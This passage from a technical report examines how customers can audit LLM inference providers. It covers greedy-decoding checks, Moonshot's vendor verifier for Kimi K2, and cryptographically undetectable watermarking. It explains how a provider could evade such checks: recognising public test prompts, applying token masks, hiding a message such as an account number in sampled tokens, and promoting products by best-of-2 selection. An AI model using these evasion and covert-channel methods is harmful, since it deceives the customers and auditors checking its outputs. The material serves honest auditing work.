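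Groq's average margin fell between those of the 16-bit copy and the copy with the 8-bit cache, which fits its advertised setup. Silicon Flow's was close to that of the 8-bit copy, which also fits its advertised setup. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, and Karvonen and colleagues think this probably explains much of the difference. They caution that a high score shows a different setup, not necessarily a worse model.

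A greedy check also covers part of the sampling step. It can reveal a token mask, a bias larger than the gap between the top two logits, or a bug that drops the most likely token. It can't reveal the temperature, cut-offs or random numbers used for other requests. Gao and colleagues similarly object that greedy decoding only checks the most likely token at each position, while many users sample.

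The provider can also see which requests ask for temperature 0, so it could serve those honestly and alter the rest without greedy checks ever detecting it. The check still protects customers who use temperature 0, because the provider can't easily tell their requests from an auditor's. Cross-entropy is harder to manipulate at this setting than at higher temperatures, since the provider has no temperature to tune. A provider could generate several candidates and send the one with the lowest cross-entropy, but this would require extra computation.

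### Moonshot's vendor tests

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open Kimi K2 model, tests other companies that host it. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* describes a checker that the company released after noticing large differences in how well vendors' versions of the model called tools. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the documentation of a testing toolkit that includes it, the checker sends a fixed set of conversations to a vendor and compares the results with those of Moonshot's own service. Its metrics measure whether the vendor's model calls a tool in the same cases as the official one and how many of the vendor model's calls follow the required schema.

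vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that Moonshot's own service made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests, with no schema errors, and that its faster "Turbo" version made 1,301. The first attempt to match this on vLLM gave very different results. Karvonen and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61 to 72 percent similarity to the official service.

The weights, the conversation format, the sampling settings and the software that reads tool calls all affect these scores, so a low score could come from any of them. A vendor serving a worse model could still raise its schema score by applying a token mask. Because the test conversations are public, a vendor could also recognise them. The baseline is Moonshot's own service, so the test can't detect a fault that Moonshot shares with its vendors.

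Moonshot AI has since added a mathematics benchmark with long answers, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, to catch cache bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. It also works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang to fix the causes, and gives vendors early access to models so that they can test their systems before release. This approach suits honest mistakes, which probably account for many of the differences.

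### Why text alone can't certify randomness

Better statistics would not close the remaining gap. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) shows how a provider can choose tokens with a secret key so that no efficient test can distinguish the result from ordinary sampling. The method is meant to let the provider recognise its own text later, but it works equally well for a provider that wants to control the random numbers.

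In the simplest version, the software writes each token as a string of bits and generates one bit at a time:

1. From the model's probabilities, it computes p, the chance that the next bit is 1.
2. It applies a keyed pseudorandom function to some of the earlier text to get a number u between 0 and 1.
3. It outputs 1 if u is less than p, and 0 otherwise.

If the probability p of a 1 is 0.7 and the function returns u = 0.62, the bit is 1 because u is less than p. This is the inverse probability transform with only two outcomes, so the output has the right probabilities. But anyone with the key can compute u in advance and therefore knows which bit will follow.

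The same key lets its owner recognise the text. *MirrorMark* (Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues, 2026) describes the score that Christ and colleagues use, which is ln(1/u) when the bit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) when it is 0. The average score per bit is 1 for unrelated text. For text generated with the key, it is 1 plus the entropy of the choice, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 the average is 1.69, so 100 such bits score about 169, compared with about 100 for unrelated text, whose total typically varies by about 10. At p = 0.99 the average is only 1.06, and a bit that the model was certain to produce adds no evidence.

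The method also stays hidden only if the text has enough entropy. If u depended only on the key and the prompt, a client who asked for a random month 50 times would get the same month every time. Christ and colleagues avoid this by generating the start of each response with fresh randomness until the text contains enough unpredictable choices. They then feed that passage into the keyed function to get the numbers for the next passage, and so on. Two responses almost never share such a passage, so the function almost never receives the same input twice.

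The average cross-entropy in Karvonen and colleagues' honest Llama runs was 0.50 nats, or about 0.7 bits, per token. If the scheme required 128 bits of entropy for each passage, the first passage would take about 180 tokens. Shorter answers, including the one-token answers that a client would use to estimate the temperature, would contain only fresh randomness. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (Wang and Shang, 2025) describes another construction that is provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, and a more practical one.

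A client can't use any efficient test of the text to certify that a provider drew its random numbers fairly, because numbers generated with a secret key would pass the same test. If they didn't, someone could tell the keyed function's output from truly random numbers by generating responses with each and running the test on them, which would break the function. Secure functions of this kind exist as long as one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on that assumption. The argument holds even if the client can send many prompts and choose each one after seeing the earlier responses.

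A provider could use such a key to hide a message in its responses, such as the customer's account number. Jiang and colleagues embed a single bit by using u for a 1 and 1 − u for a 0. Both are equally random, so the token probabilities don't change and the tests in this section would not detect the message. A replay check with an agreed seed would, because many of the tokens would not match that seed.

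The result doesn't protect a provider that wants to change how often something happens. If the provider used best-of-2 to promote a product that the model recommends in 30 percent of its answers, the rate would rise to 51 percent. A customer who knows the original rate could detect the change with about 45 responses. But if the provider does this only for a few customers who each ask once, no customer has enough data to notice.
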